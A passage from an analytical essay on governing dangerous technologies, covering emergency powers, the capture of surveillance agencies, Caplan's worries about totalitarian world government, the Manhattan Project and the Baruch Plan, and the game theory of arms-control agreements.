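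But the two men disagreed less than this suggests. In a letter in *Responses to Joy in Wired*, Kurzweil described their disagreement as one about the "granularity" of relinquishment, and accepted that relinquishment at the right level should be part of the response. In *Promise and Peril* (2000) he called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. A narrow ban, such as one on machines that can copy themselves in the open air, would leave nearly all of nanotechnology alone, and most researchers would have no reason to break it, but it might not stop a determined terrorist. Kurzweil's argument is therefore a case against broad bans, and doesn't settle how much policing a narrow one would need.

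### Powers that outlast their emergency

Emergency powers usually begin with a real threat. A legislature lets the government act without some of the usual approvals because waiting would be dangerous. The trouble starts when someone has to decide the danger is over. A minister who gives the powers up a month before an attack will take the blame, while one who keeps them a year too long may never hear a complaint. By then the police have found the powers convenient for other work, and agencies have hired staff to use them.

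Emergency powers can outlast their purpose without expanding. President Carter declared a national emergency over the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979, and every president since has renewed it, but the United States has continued to hold elections. In Germany, emergency powers both lasted and expanded. The day after the Reichstag fire in February 1933, President Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended civil liberties. Hitler's government used it to arrest its opponents, and it stayed in force until 1945.

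In a more ordinary case, the French government declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and police soon used it to put climate activists under house arrest during the international climate conference in the city. Parliament kept extending the emergency for nearly two years. It ended only after a new law made versions of several emergency powers permanent.

Using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, Lührmann and Rooney (2021) found in *Autocratization by Decree* that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative to the underlying risk. In a hypothetical period when 4 in every 100 democracies would otherwise have declined, a 75 per cent increase would raise the number to 7.

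It is hard to tell how much of this the emergency powers caused. Wars, uprisings and economic collapse lead governments to declare emergencies, but they also damage democracies directly. A leader who already plans to dismantle the constitution may also declare an emergency because it is convenient, and might have found another way without it. Researchers can adjust for a war or a recession, but they can't easily measure what a president intended. The study is good evidence that emergencies are a time to watch a government closely, but weaker evidence that extra powers will turn a well-meaning government bad.

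*Pandemic Backsliding* (Edgell et al., 2021) tracked violations of democratic standards in 144 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic, such as emergency measures with no time limit and restrictions on the media or the legislature. It found no sign that governments that committed more violations had lower death rates. Governments that silence journalists may also under-report deaths, but this would make the violators look better than they were, so it doesn't explain away the result. The finding counts against the excuse that abuses were necessary to keep people safe. It doesn't show that emergency measures were useless, since a government could close schools or borders without violating any of these standards.

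The usual remedy is to give emergency powers an expiry date and have somebody other than the government decide whether to renew them. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that a legislature should need a larger majority each time it extends a state of emergency, so that a determined minority can eventually end it.

Emergency powers that expire unless renewed suit an attack or an epidemic much better than they suit a black ball, Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. In his account, a vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the dangerous technology and closes when people can afford a defence against it or lose the ability to use it. If neither happens, the world is permanently vulnerable. If a legislature let the policing of easy nukes (nuclear weapons that almost anyone could make) lapse after six months, people could then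 use them to destroy cities. The emergency would have no end, and the officials who run the protective system could truthfully say so at every renewal. They could also say so when it was false, and the claim would be hard to check because much of the evidence would be secret.

### How capture works

Even if the officials in charge are sincere, a system that can watch and stop anybody is very useful to people with other aims, who have a strong reason to seek jobs in it.

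A faction inside a global protector could take control without force, first through the appointments office and then through the bodies that supervise it. When Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922, the post looked administrative, but it gave him influence over appointments, which he used to fill the party with people who owed him their careers. By the time his rivals understood the danger, the meetings that could have removed him were full of his supporters.

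A surveillance agency also has an advantage over its supervisors, because they are among the people it watches. Whoever controls the feeds from something like Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon can learn which judge is wavering and which official is talking to a journalist. They can then stretch the definition of the threat. "Preparing an attack" might come to include publishing the location of the agency's servers, and later criticising the agency in a way that could encourage attackers. Each step still requires many officers to go along with it, but replacing them with software would remove that obstacle too.

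The founders can make capture harder by dividing up appointments, rotating staff and denying the agency access to its supervisors' communications. Bostrom suggests a similar safeguard, in which several independent parties would have to approve the system's use. This works as long as the parties stay independent, so a patient faction will try to undermine their independence.

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022) that ordinary politics can corrupt a protective state even if no one captures it. He disputes the assumption that a state able to prevent a catastrophe will do so. Economists have known for centuries that farm subsidies are wasteful, yet almost every country has them because they benefit a small, politically active group. A state with total surveillance could similarly stay rich and powerful without stopping pandemics, and might even start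 one to keep its position. He concludes that such surveillance would probably do more harm than good even if reducing the risk of extinction were all that mattered.

The comparison with farm subsidies is limited. Subsidies survive because each taxpayer loses a little and hardly notices, whereas a pandemic that kills billions would kill ministers and their families too. Rulers therefore have a strong interest in preventing such a pandemic, but a much weaker interest in preventing a disaster that would strike a distant province that votes against them. Tabarrok's point is more convincing in that second case. He also argues that surveillance is unnecessary because vaccines, drugs and protective equipment could provide enough protection. When they can, the pathogen is not a black ball in Bostrom's sense. Tabarrok's doubts about whether states have the will to prevent disasters apply to black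 balls as well, and Bostrom has no general answer to them.

A captured protector may also become worse at its original job. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in "The totalitarian threat", his chapter in the collection by Bostrom and Cirkovic, that people under totalitarian governments are afraid to pass on bad news because warning of a disaster sounds like dissent. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But he got nuclear weapons very quickly by making them the top priority of the Soviet economy. Caplan concludes that such governments are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously. That combination suits a protector poorly, because its main task is to notice new inventions.

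### Why past tyrannies ended

Caplan defines totalitarian governments as those that try to change human behaviour radically through an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy. He estimates that they killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He says the best thing about them is that the main ones did not last long, and asks whether this was inevitable or lucky.

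Caplan thinks the major totalitarian regimes ended mostly through luck. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. Hitler had no serious opponents at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so a more cautious Hitler could probably have ruled until he died, as Stalin and Mao did. Caplan points out that the Soviet and Chinese systems were most secure when they performed worst, while millions starved, and that reforms began when conditions were comparatively good. This counts against the common explanation that the systems changed because communism didn't work.

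Totalitarian rule weakened in the Soviet Union and China when their leaders changed. Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and let some of Stalin's victims back into the party. The men who removed Khrushchev were less critical of Stalin, but as they aged it became hard to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to take over. Mikhail Gorbachev became leader in 1985, aged 54, and by 1991 the Soviet Union had collapsed. In China, Deng Xiaoping took power after a short struggle following Mao's death in 1976. He let farmers work privately and moved towards a market economy. China remained a dictatorship but stopped being totalitarian. Caplan thinks both parties could have prevented these changes if they had cared more about keeping power. The Politburo could have considered only hardliners, and Mao could have had Deng killed.

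Caplan argues that new leaders of totalitarian governments wanted change partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials were the most likely to travel to those countries, so those at the top lost faith in their own system. A government can prevent this by cutting off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it can't borrow ideas from abroad, and it falls behind until its neighbours are strong enough to remove it at little risk.

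The evidence for this is thin, as Caplan admits. There have been few such governments, and the communist ones in Europe fell together, so he counts those as basically one observation. North Korea also fits his account less well than it did. The Kim family has now passed power from father to son twice, and the state has outlived the Soviet Union. It is very poor, as Caplan would expect, but it has nuclear weapons, so no one could now remove it at little risk. A tyranny with a dangerous technology can therefore block one of the ways Caplan thinks such governments could end, even in a world of many countries.

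### What a world government would change

A totalitarian world government would escape the dilemma. Its officials would have no other country to envy, so future leaders would have less reason to doubt the system, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation would even help, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule for officials to follow than "avoid all change that threatens us". The three totalitarian states permanently at war in Orwell's *1984* would be nearly as stable, since each would only have to keep up with two other stagnant societies.

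Bostrom concedes that global governance could create a world order with a "single point of failure", because a captured government might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

Caplan doubts that better surveillance, such as telescreens, would have made totalitarian governments last longer. Stalin's successors kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the people who ended the system were closet sceptics inside the party, whom he thinks cameras would not have exposed. He worries more about brain scans that could detect private doubts, governments breeding citizens for obedience, and drugs that make people docile. Longer lives for rulers would matter too, since he thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine had been able to keep them in peak condition. But Caplan may underestimate cameras and microphones,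 because a High-tech Panopticon would record what officials say to their families and friends, and closet sceptics tend to give themselves away in those conversations.

He estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall during that time, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country remains. These figures imply that he sees at most a 20 per cent chance of a single world state, because 25 per cent of 20 per cent is already the full 5 per cent.

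Caplan describes the estimate as guesswork, and no data could test it. The useful part is his view that lasting tyranny would be 250 times as likely under a single world state as in a world with at least as many countries as now. He still gives a single world state a 75 per cent chance of avoiding it. In a 2008 post for Econlib, he said he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that crusades against global warming and asteroids would end in totalitarianism, and that anyone frightened by the chapter was taking him too seriously.

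He fears that exaggerated warnings of doom will lead people to accept a world government and so cause an unexpected catastrophe. He concedes that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. But he thinks history shows that people underrate moderation and inaction, and that many problems they called intolerable did less harm than the attempts to solve them.

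### What defenders can say in reply

Many strong states have stayed free. The governments of Sweden, Canada and Britain can tax almost any income, find almost any resident and defeat any private army, yet they still leave office when they lose an election. Their record is good evidence that great power doesn't always corrupt its holders, that capture isn't inevitable and that emergency powers can end. Britain's wartime government could direct people to jobs and detain them without trial, but voters still voted Churchill out in 1945, before the war with Japan was over.

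It does not answer the argument about lock-in, because all these countries had neighbours. Their citizens could move abroad, and voters could compare their own hospitals and police with other people's. Caplan lists both as benefits of competition between governments, which have to treat people decently to keep them and their money. When a strong state did become a tyranny, as Germany did, other states could defeat it. A world government would have to stay free without any of this help, and that has never been tried.

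Defenders can also say that a protector needs only a narrow mandate, not total power. An office that screens orders for synthetic DNA has no army and no say over schools or newspapers. It holds no dangerous weapon, so Joy's objection doesn't apply to it, and a faction that captured it would gain little. An agency that has to find one plotter among 8 billion people may have an equally narrow purpose, but it must be able to watch everybody and intervene anywhere, and whoever captures it gains those abilities. If a mandate limits only what an agency is supposed to do, and not what it is able to do, it protects people only when somebody else is strong enough to enforce it.

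Mandates can also grow. Caplan imagines a global environmental agency with enough power to achieve its goals. Because almost everything people make or burn affects the environment, the agency would end up controlling much of its members' domestic economic policy, and might eventually become a political union. He does not claim that this must happen, and some world bodies have stayed within their mandates. The Universal Postal Union has coordinated international mail since 1874 without trying to govern its members, though it also has no power to force a country to deliver mail.

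In correspondence that Caplan reports, Bostrom replies that a world without a common government isn't safe from permanent tyranny either, since one country might make a breakthrough in nanotechnology or artificial intelligence and use it to subjugate the rest. A democratic world government might protect people against that better than the present arrangement. Of the replies, only this one addresses the lock-in argument directly. Caplan answers that a world government will come about democratically or not at all, and that the danger begins afterwards, when it may decay. He also thinks modern communications make it highly implausible that any country could keep such a breakthrough to itself long enough to realign world politics; the United States kept its monopoly of the atomic bomb for four years.

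## The atomic bomb as counter-weapon and the plan for international control

The American monopoly of the atomic bomb began as a defensive measure. German chemists split uranium atoms at the end of 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler feared that he would get a bomb first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to warn President Roosevelt. Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941, which grew into the Manhattan Project. The US Army ran it, with British scientists as junior partners. In its peak year the project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP, according to Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022), an essay about arms races in which the other side was not racing. The scientists who pushed for the bomb wanted it as a counter-weapon, because they thought Germany would not dare to use an atomic bomb if the Allies had one too.

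### What the Allies knew about the German bomb

Fear of a German bomb peaked among American scientists in the middle of 1942. On his blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein quotes a memo from that June by Arthur Compton, who headed the American bomb project's Chicago laboratory. Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had seen no intelligence about German work and assumed that German physicists were as good as his own. That assumption was sensible, but the memo also supported his case for speeding up the American project.

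The Germans knew what the Americans knew, and at about the same time they decided not to build a bomb. They expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Belfield adds that Werner Heisenberg, their leading physicist, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, which Edward Teller had also worried about in America. The Germans thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed, and kept studying reactors on a small scale.

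The Allies learned this slowly. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress, because Heisenberg was too easy to keep track of and there was no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, did not accept this as final. He wrote in January 1944 that somebody first had to explain away reports that Germany had enough raw material. In February Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few members of Congress that they were probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was speaking of the race in the past tense to some of the same men. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific leader of a mission that searched captured German laboratories, reported that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the following spring,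 when the Allies had captured the German scientists and their equipment.

Groves was right that failing to find a German bomb project didn't prove there wasn't one, and a mistake could have led to the destruction of London. But by his standard, the Allies could establish that the counter-weapon was unnecessary only by conquering Germany, and by then the Americans had nearly finished building it.

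### Why the work went on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler. Miller's *leaving manhatten project* (2005) quotes a 1985 article in which Rotblat wrote that he never imagined the Allies using the bomb, even against Germany. In another part of the article, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History publishes as the *Rotblat Account*, he recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were then dying every day fighting Germany.

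Late in 1944, when it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their project, Rotblat asked to leave. Security agents had compiled a thick file in which they accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that they had made up the evidence, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Holdren's *Retrospective*, an obituary in Science, describes him as the only scientist to leave on moral grounds. His motives may have been mixed, since he had left his wife behind in Poland.

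The reason Rotblat's colleagues most often gave for staying was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off worrying about its later use until there was peace. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no scruples and were content to let other people decide. Rotblat was recalling these conversations decades later, but none of the reasons he reported concerned Germany.

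Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, anticipated the change of purpose. He told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they were thinking of using the bomb against Japan. Japan had no atomic bomb to deter. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

### The security dilemma

In 1950, the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma, in which one side's efforts to be safe lead others to arm. He argued that groups with no authority above them never feel entirely secure, so they keep competing even if nobody wants a war.

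Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the severity of the security dilemma depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard or costly it is to attack with the available technology compared with defending against it. It also depends on whether other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A country that builds fortresses along its border becomes safer without frightening its neighbours much. The dilemma is most severe when attackers have the advantage and a weapon bought for defence looks the same as one bought for attack.

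The atomic bomb of 1945 came close to this worst case. No air defence could be sure of stopping every bomber, and a bomb kept to deter an attack looks the same as one meant to start a war. Jervis thought the dilemma eased later, once both superpowers could retaliate after a surprise attack.

The Soviet Union raced in response to the Manhattan Project, though Germany did not. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early attempts to govern the bomb, reports that its use on Japan led the Soviet Union to accelerate its own project. Soviet spies had already infiltrated the American project. The Soviet secret police also translated the official American report on how the bomb was made and printed 30,000 copies.

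American officials still expected their monopoly to last many years. Groves wrote in 1948 that comparing Soviet industry with American industry was like comparing an oxcart with an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The United States then developed the far more powerful hydrogen bomb and tested it in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in 1955. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the number of bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

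Stalin might have built a bomb even if the Americans had not. The Soviet programme had started during the war, and the basic physics was public. But the Manhattan Project almost certainly helped him get one sooner, by proving that a bomb would work and supplying much of the method. Belfield thinks the project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade, because the United States would have found it hard to justify the cost in peacetime.

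### Races with nobody in the other lane

Belfield's other main example of a mistaken race is the "missile gap". In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the Gaither Report warned the American government that the United States was falling behind in missiles. By the summer of 1958, the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. A force of that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the country unable to retaliate.

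Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, spent seventy-hour weeks on this problem. He didn't join RAND's generous pension scheme because he didn't expect to live to collect it. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles at four, while the United States had about forty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had lied when he boasted of turning out missiles like sausages.

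Belfield estimates that by then the scare had brought the build-up of these missiles forward by about five years, and the United States did not slow down when it learned the truth. The Soviet Union made a similar mistake about biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, but Soviet officials assumed that the Americans would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Partly for that reason, the Soviet Union violated the treaty and built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

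Readers of the essay objected that Belfield was judging with hindsight. They argued that if Hitler alone had had the bomb, the result would have been so terrible that building a deterrent was reasonable given what people knew in 1942. Belfield agrees, but replies that this doesn't justify carrying on as before once the intelligence improved. Another reader pointed out that he had chosen cases that fitted his argument. He concedes that he did not investigate whether governments overestimate their rivals more often than they underestimate them, and the Americans badly underestimated the Soviet bomb project. A version of the argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) also accepts that some sprints for new weapons are not mistakes.

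His examples do show that very able people can be wrong about whether they are in a race, and that secrecy makes the error harder to correct. The American government classified the 1961 estimate above Top Secret, so most people who believed in the missile gap could not find out that it didn't exist.

### A plan to own the dangerous work

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr foresaw a nuclear arms race before anyone had built a bomb. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating. Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt when they met, but Roosevelt mostly wondered afterward whether Bohr was a security risk.

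After Hiroshima, the idea became official policy. In January 1946 the American government set up a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, the former chairman of a large public power company. A group of consultants led by Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote the committee's plan, which was finished in March.

The consultants did not think inspections would be enough. A country with its own uranium plants could use them to make either reactor fuel or bomb material, and inspectors would have to guess which it intended. The plan therefore gave all the dangerous work to a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, which would own the world's uranium mines and processing plants. Once only the Authority could lawfully refine uranium, an inspector who found anyone else refining it would know it was a violation, whatever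 the purpose.

Countries could still run peaceful reactors under licence. The Authority would "denature" the fuel, which the consultants believed would make it impossible to use in a bomb. The Authority would also do its own research, including research on weapons. *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history published by Los Alamos, explains that the consultants thought an agency that only enforced the rules would not know enough to recognise new threats (Summerscales, 2026).

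The consultants also wanted to spread the Authority's plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a decisive lead if the system broke down and governments seized the plants on their own soil. The Authority would have a monopoly on the dangerous work but not superior force, so its main protection against a great power was that a seizure would warn everyone else.

### Who disarms first

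President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch first changed the plan to return much of the mining and refining to private industry and to add penalties for violations. The earlier report had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to a history by the US Energy Department's OSTI. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack, that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

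Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later, on 19 June 1946. Under his plan, countries would promise never to make or use atomic weapons. They would destroy all existing ones, which only the United States had, within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council would supervise the treaty, with its permanent members keeping their veto.

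Baruch made the veto his main issue, although it probably mattered little, since removing it would not have made a great power any easier to punish. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were privately calling his position unrealistic. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, and even to declare war, whatever the Security Council decided.

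The order of the steps was much more important. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would eliminate its own bombs only when the Authority could prevent any other country from building one (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). If the process had collapsed after the survey, the Americans would have kept their bombs and learned which Soviet sites to bomb. Gromyko wanted the United States to eliminate its bombs first. If the process had collapsed after that, the Soviet Union could have continued its own project in secret.

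Wallace wrote to Truman that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to disclose information about both before the United States decided whether to continue.

In theory, the two countries could have moved in small, matching steps, but it is hard to trade American bombs for Soviet secrets in equal portions. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a further obstacle, which affects arms control in general. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack.

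At the end of December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan required control of Soviet uranium, so the vote could not put it into effect without Soviet agreement.

### Whether agreement was ever possible

Historians disagree about whether the talks could have succeeded. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes for them to fail. After August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to getting a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Soviet documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was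 possible or desirable. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb too. By mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had and went on negotiating for propaganda.

Others put more blame on the Americans. The historian Shane Maddock suggests that Baruch designed his plan as a propaganda ploy. Summerscales reports that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal report but rejected Baruch's version at once. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation, but he thought Americans should still ask why they had failed. He criticised his government for not approaching Soviet leaders directly, and for urging openness while guarding its own secrets.

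A more generous American offer would have met some of the Soviet objections, but there is little reason to think that Stalin would have given up his bomb in return. One historian has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Belfield asks what would have happened if nobody had built a bomb until after Stalin's death in 1953. If he is right that the wartime project brought the bomb forward by about a decade, then building it as a counter-weapon also helped to defeat the plan for international control, because the negotiations had to take place while Stalin was in power. But this depends on guesses about when the bomb would otherwise have appeared and what Stalin's successors would have done.

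The plan might have failed even with Soviet support, because it relied on two mistaken technical beliefs. The first was that uranium ore was rare enough for one body to control, but by the 1950s it had turned out to be much more common. The second was that reactor fuel could be denatured, or made unusable in weapons, which is not technically possible. The Authority would soon have had to search for secret mines all over the world and guard the fuel in every licensed reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency, set up in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities but does not own the world's uranium.

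### Russell's threat and Niebuhr's doubts

If the Soviet Union refused international control, the United States could try to force it to agree. Several American generals favoured preventive war while their country still had a monopoly on atomic weapons. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed telling Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. Burnham (1947), in *The Struggle for the World*, wanted to destroy the Communist state by political subversion, with air strikes if that failed.

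Bertrand Russell, the philosopher who had hoped in 1945 for a peaceful American hegemony, also wanted the United States to threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept an international authority with a monopoly of atomic weapons. A listener at one of his speeches remembered him arguing that the two superpowers would sooner or later fight a war far worse than either world war, and that the only way to prevent it was to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Scholars still dispute whether he supported an attack or only the threat of one. In a 1959 BBC interview, Russell said he had expected the Soviets to give way, but conceded that nobody should make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

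Russell's argument depends on his certainty that nuclear war was coming. If it was, a smaller war in 1948 might have saved many lives. But Washington and Moscow have now both had the bomb for 77 years without fighting a nuclear war. Russell also assumed that the Soviet Union would give in or lose, although the United States had very few bombs in the late 1940s and the Red Army could have invaded western Europe.

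The American government never launched a preventive war. The public was tired of war, and some officials thought an unprovoked attack would violate American principles. Officials also expected the atomic monopoly to last a long time, which may have helped prevent a war because they saw no urgent need to strike.

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought the goal itself was an illusion. "The Illusion of World Government" (1949) mainly addressed people who hoped nations would agree to a world constitution. Niebuhr argued that nobody can create a government by decree, although a tyranny can sometimes impose one, and that governments have only a limited ability to hold a community together. Most people obey the law because they already share loyalties, habits and ideas of justice. The police can deal with a small minority who don't, but not with half the population. He also wrote in *World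 Community and World Government*, which Providence magazine republished in 2021, that governments presuppose community and "cannot create it".

Niebuhr did not think that fear of the bomb would unite the world. He said people had often united against a common enemy, but he knew of no case of them forming a community because they feared one another. Hobbes had argued almost the opposite, that mutual fear leads people to accept a ruler.

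Governments can create some of the loyalty they need. In the nineteenth century the French state used schools and military service to teach millions of peasants to speak French and think of themselves as French. But this took generations, and the state already controlled the territory. Niebuhr's argument also applies less strongly to a body with one narrow task, such as the Atomic Development Authority, than to a full world government. Russell's proposal falls under Niebuhr's exception for tyranny. An American ultimatum might have created a world authority, but force would have had to hold it together for a long time.

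### Secrecy and the president's finger

The bomb also concentrated power within the United States. Very few members of Congress knew what the Manhattan Project was for, and Truman learned the details only after he became president. The historian Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the project became a model for later American government. Officials kept classifying information and hiding spending as they had during the war, and the president's control of the bomb made Congress and the public more willing to treat him as a permanent wartime commander.

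Presidential control began as a restraint on the military. The original order allowed the air force to keep dropping atomic bombs on Japan as they became ready. After Nagasaki, Truman reserved the decision to drop more for himself. According to Wallace's diary, Truman told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

Today the US president can order a nuclear attack without anyone's consent, including that of the Secretary of Defense. He may consult his advisers, but he doesn't have to. He proves his identity with a code and gives the order, and the military passes it to the crews who launch the weapons. Officers must refuse a clearly illegal order, but they would have only minutes to decide whether it was one.

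In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Elaine Scarry, a professor of literature at Harvard, argues that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy. The American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and a conventional war needs large numbers of soldiers, who can refuse to fight. Scarry sees both as ways for a population to withhold its consent. With nuclear weapons, a handful of people can kill millions before anyone else can consent or refuse. She wants the weapons abolished because she thinks no democracy can control them.

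Defenders of presidential authority say that deterrence requires a fast response. A missile from Russia would reach the United States in about half an hour, and one from a nearby submarine could arrive much sooner. Once the military had detected and assessed the attack, the president might have only a few minutes to launch American land-based missiles before the enemy destroyed them. Congress could not debate in that time. If retaliation needed its approval, an enemy might hope to win by striking before Congress could vote.

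The argument from speed is strongest for land-based missiles that are already under attack. American submarines at sea would probably survive, so the president could wait for hours and still retaliate, with time to find out whether the warning was false. The argument gives much less support to sole authority over a first strike, when no missiles are on their way. A bill introduced in 2016 by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have required Congress to declare war before the president could use nuclear weapons first, but Congress did not pass it. Some critics say such limits would weaken American promises to defend allies against a conventional invasion. That is a real disadvantage, though an invasion large enough for the president to consider using nuclear weapons would probably leave more time for a decision than a missile attack.

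### Did the bomb keep the peace?

In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech reproduced by Atomic Archive, Baruch said that the terror created by weapons had never stopped people from using them. So far, he seems to have been too pessimistic. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other in a major war. Many people conclude that the bomb kept the peace because both governments knew that a war would destroy them. The two countries quarrelled over Berlin and Cuba, for example, but drew back each time.

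The peace between the United States and the Soviet Union has other possible explanations. Both countries remembered the Second World War, neither needed the other's territory, and a taboo against using nuclear weapons grew stronger over time. The peace was not always secure, either. President Kennedy later put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even.

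A long peace is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year since 1949, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years would still have been 46 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, it would have been about 2 per cent. The record is strong evidence against Russell's belief that war was nearly certain, but it doesn't show whether the system is safe or would fail about once a century.

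The mutual fear that is said to have kept the peace began only after the United States lost its monopoly on the bomb. During the monopoly, the United States could not get Stalin to accept inspections or loosen his hold on eastern Europe. This supports a balance between armed rivals more than a central protector, although Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan disagree about whether more nuclear states would make such a balance safer. A defender of central power could reply that the United States never issued the ultimatum Russell wanted, so nobody knows what it would have achieved.

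Zaidi and Dafoe caution that these years amount to roughly a single observation, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome, so the failure of the Baruch Plan does not show that international control always fails. They think we can learn more from how the people involved reasoned. The quarrel over who should disarm first could arise with any weapon that one side has and the other wants. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. That fits the history of nuclear weapons, which only governments could build and which required large plants. Bostrom's hypothetical easy nukes would require neither, so partial enforcement would leave many people free to make them.

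## Restraint: renouncing or limiting a technology by agreement

Countries kept trying to control weapons of mass destruction by agreement after the Baruch Plan failed. Most have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and nearly all have promised to give up biological and chemical ones, although no world authority can force them to comply. Most have kept their promises, but the Soviet Union broke its promise on biological weapons for almost twenty years.

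### Why a party keeps its promise

An agreement to abstain from a technology is likely to hold if each party would rather everyone abstained than nobody did, can tell when others cheat, and would lose by being caught cheating itself.

Suppose a government gains 10 by cheating undetected, loses 15 if the others detect it, and gets 0 by keeping the agreement. If the chance of detection is 30 per cent, cheating gains it 2.5 on average (70 per cent of 10, minus 30 per cent of 15). If the chance is 50 per cent, cheating loses it 2.5 on average. The break-even point is 40 per cent, so inspectors can miss more than half of all violations and cheating will still leave the government worse off on average.

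The break-even point is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. If undetected cheating would gain 100 instead of 10, cheating is worthwhile until the chance of detection reaches 87 per cent. If the gain is still 10 but getting caught costs only 1, the break-even point is 91 per cent. The penalty also has to come before a government finishes a bomb, because afterwards the government may be too dangerous to punish.

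All this assumes that each party wants to cheat, but sometimes neither does. In the earlier example of two rivals, being the only one to build a weapon was worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. Suppose that building alone is worth only 2, because the weapon is expensive and might hurt its owner. Each rival then prefers to refrain if the other does, and builds only for fear that the other will. With the other payoffs unchanged, a rival does better to refrain if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to refrain. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who need one another to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone.

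In a stag hunt, inspections reassure honest parties, and penalties are hardly needed. But governments often can't tell whether they are in a stag hunt. A government that wrongly believes its rival is tempted to cheat may arm itself when both would happily have abstained.

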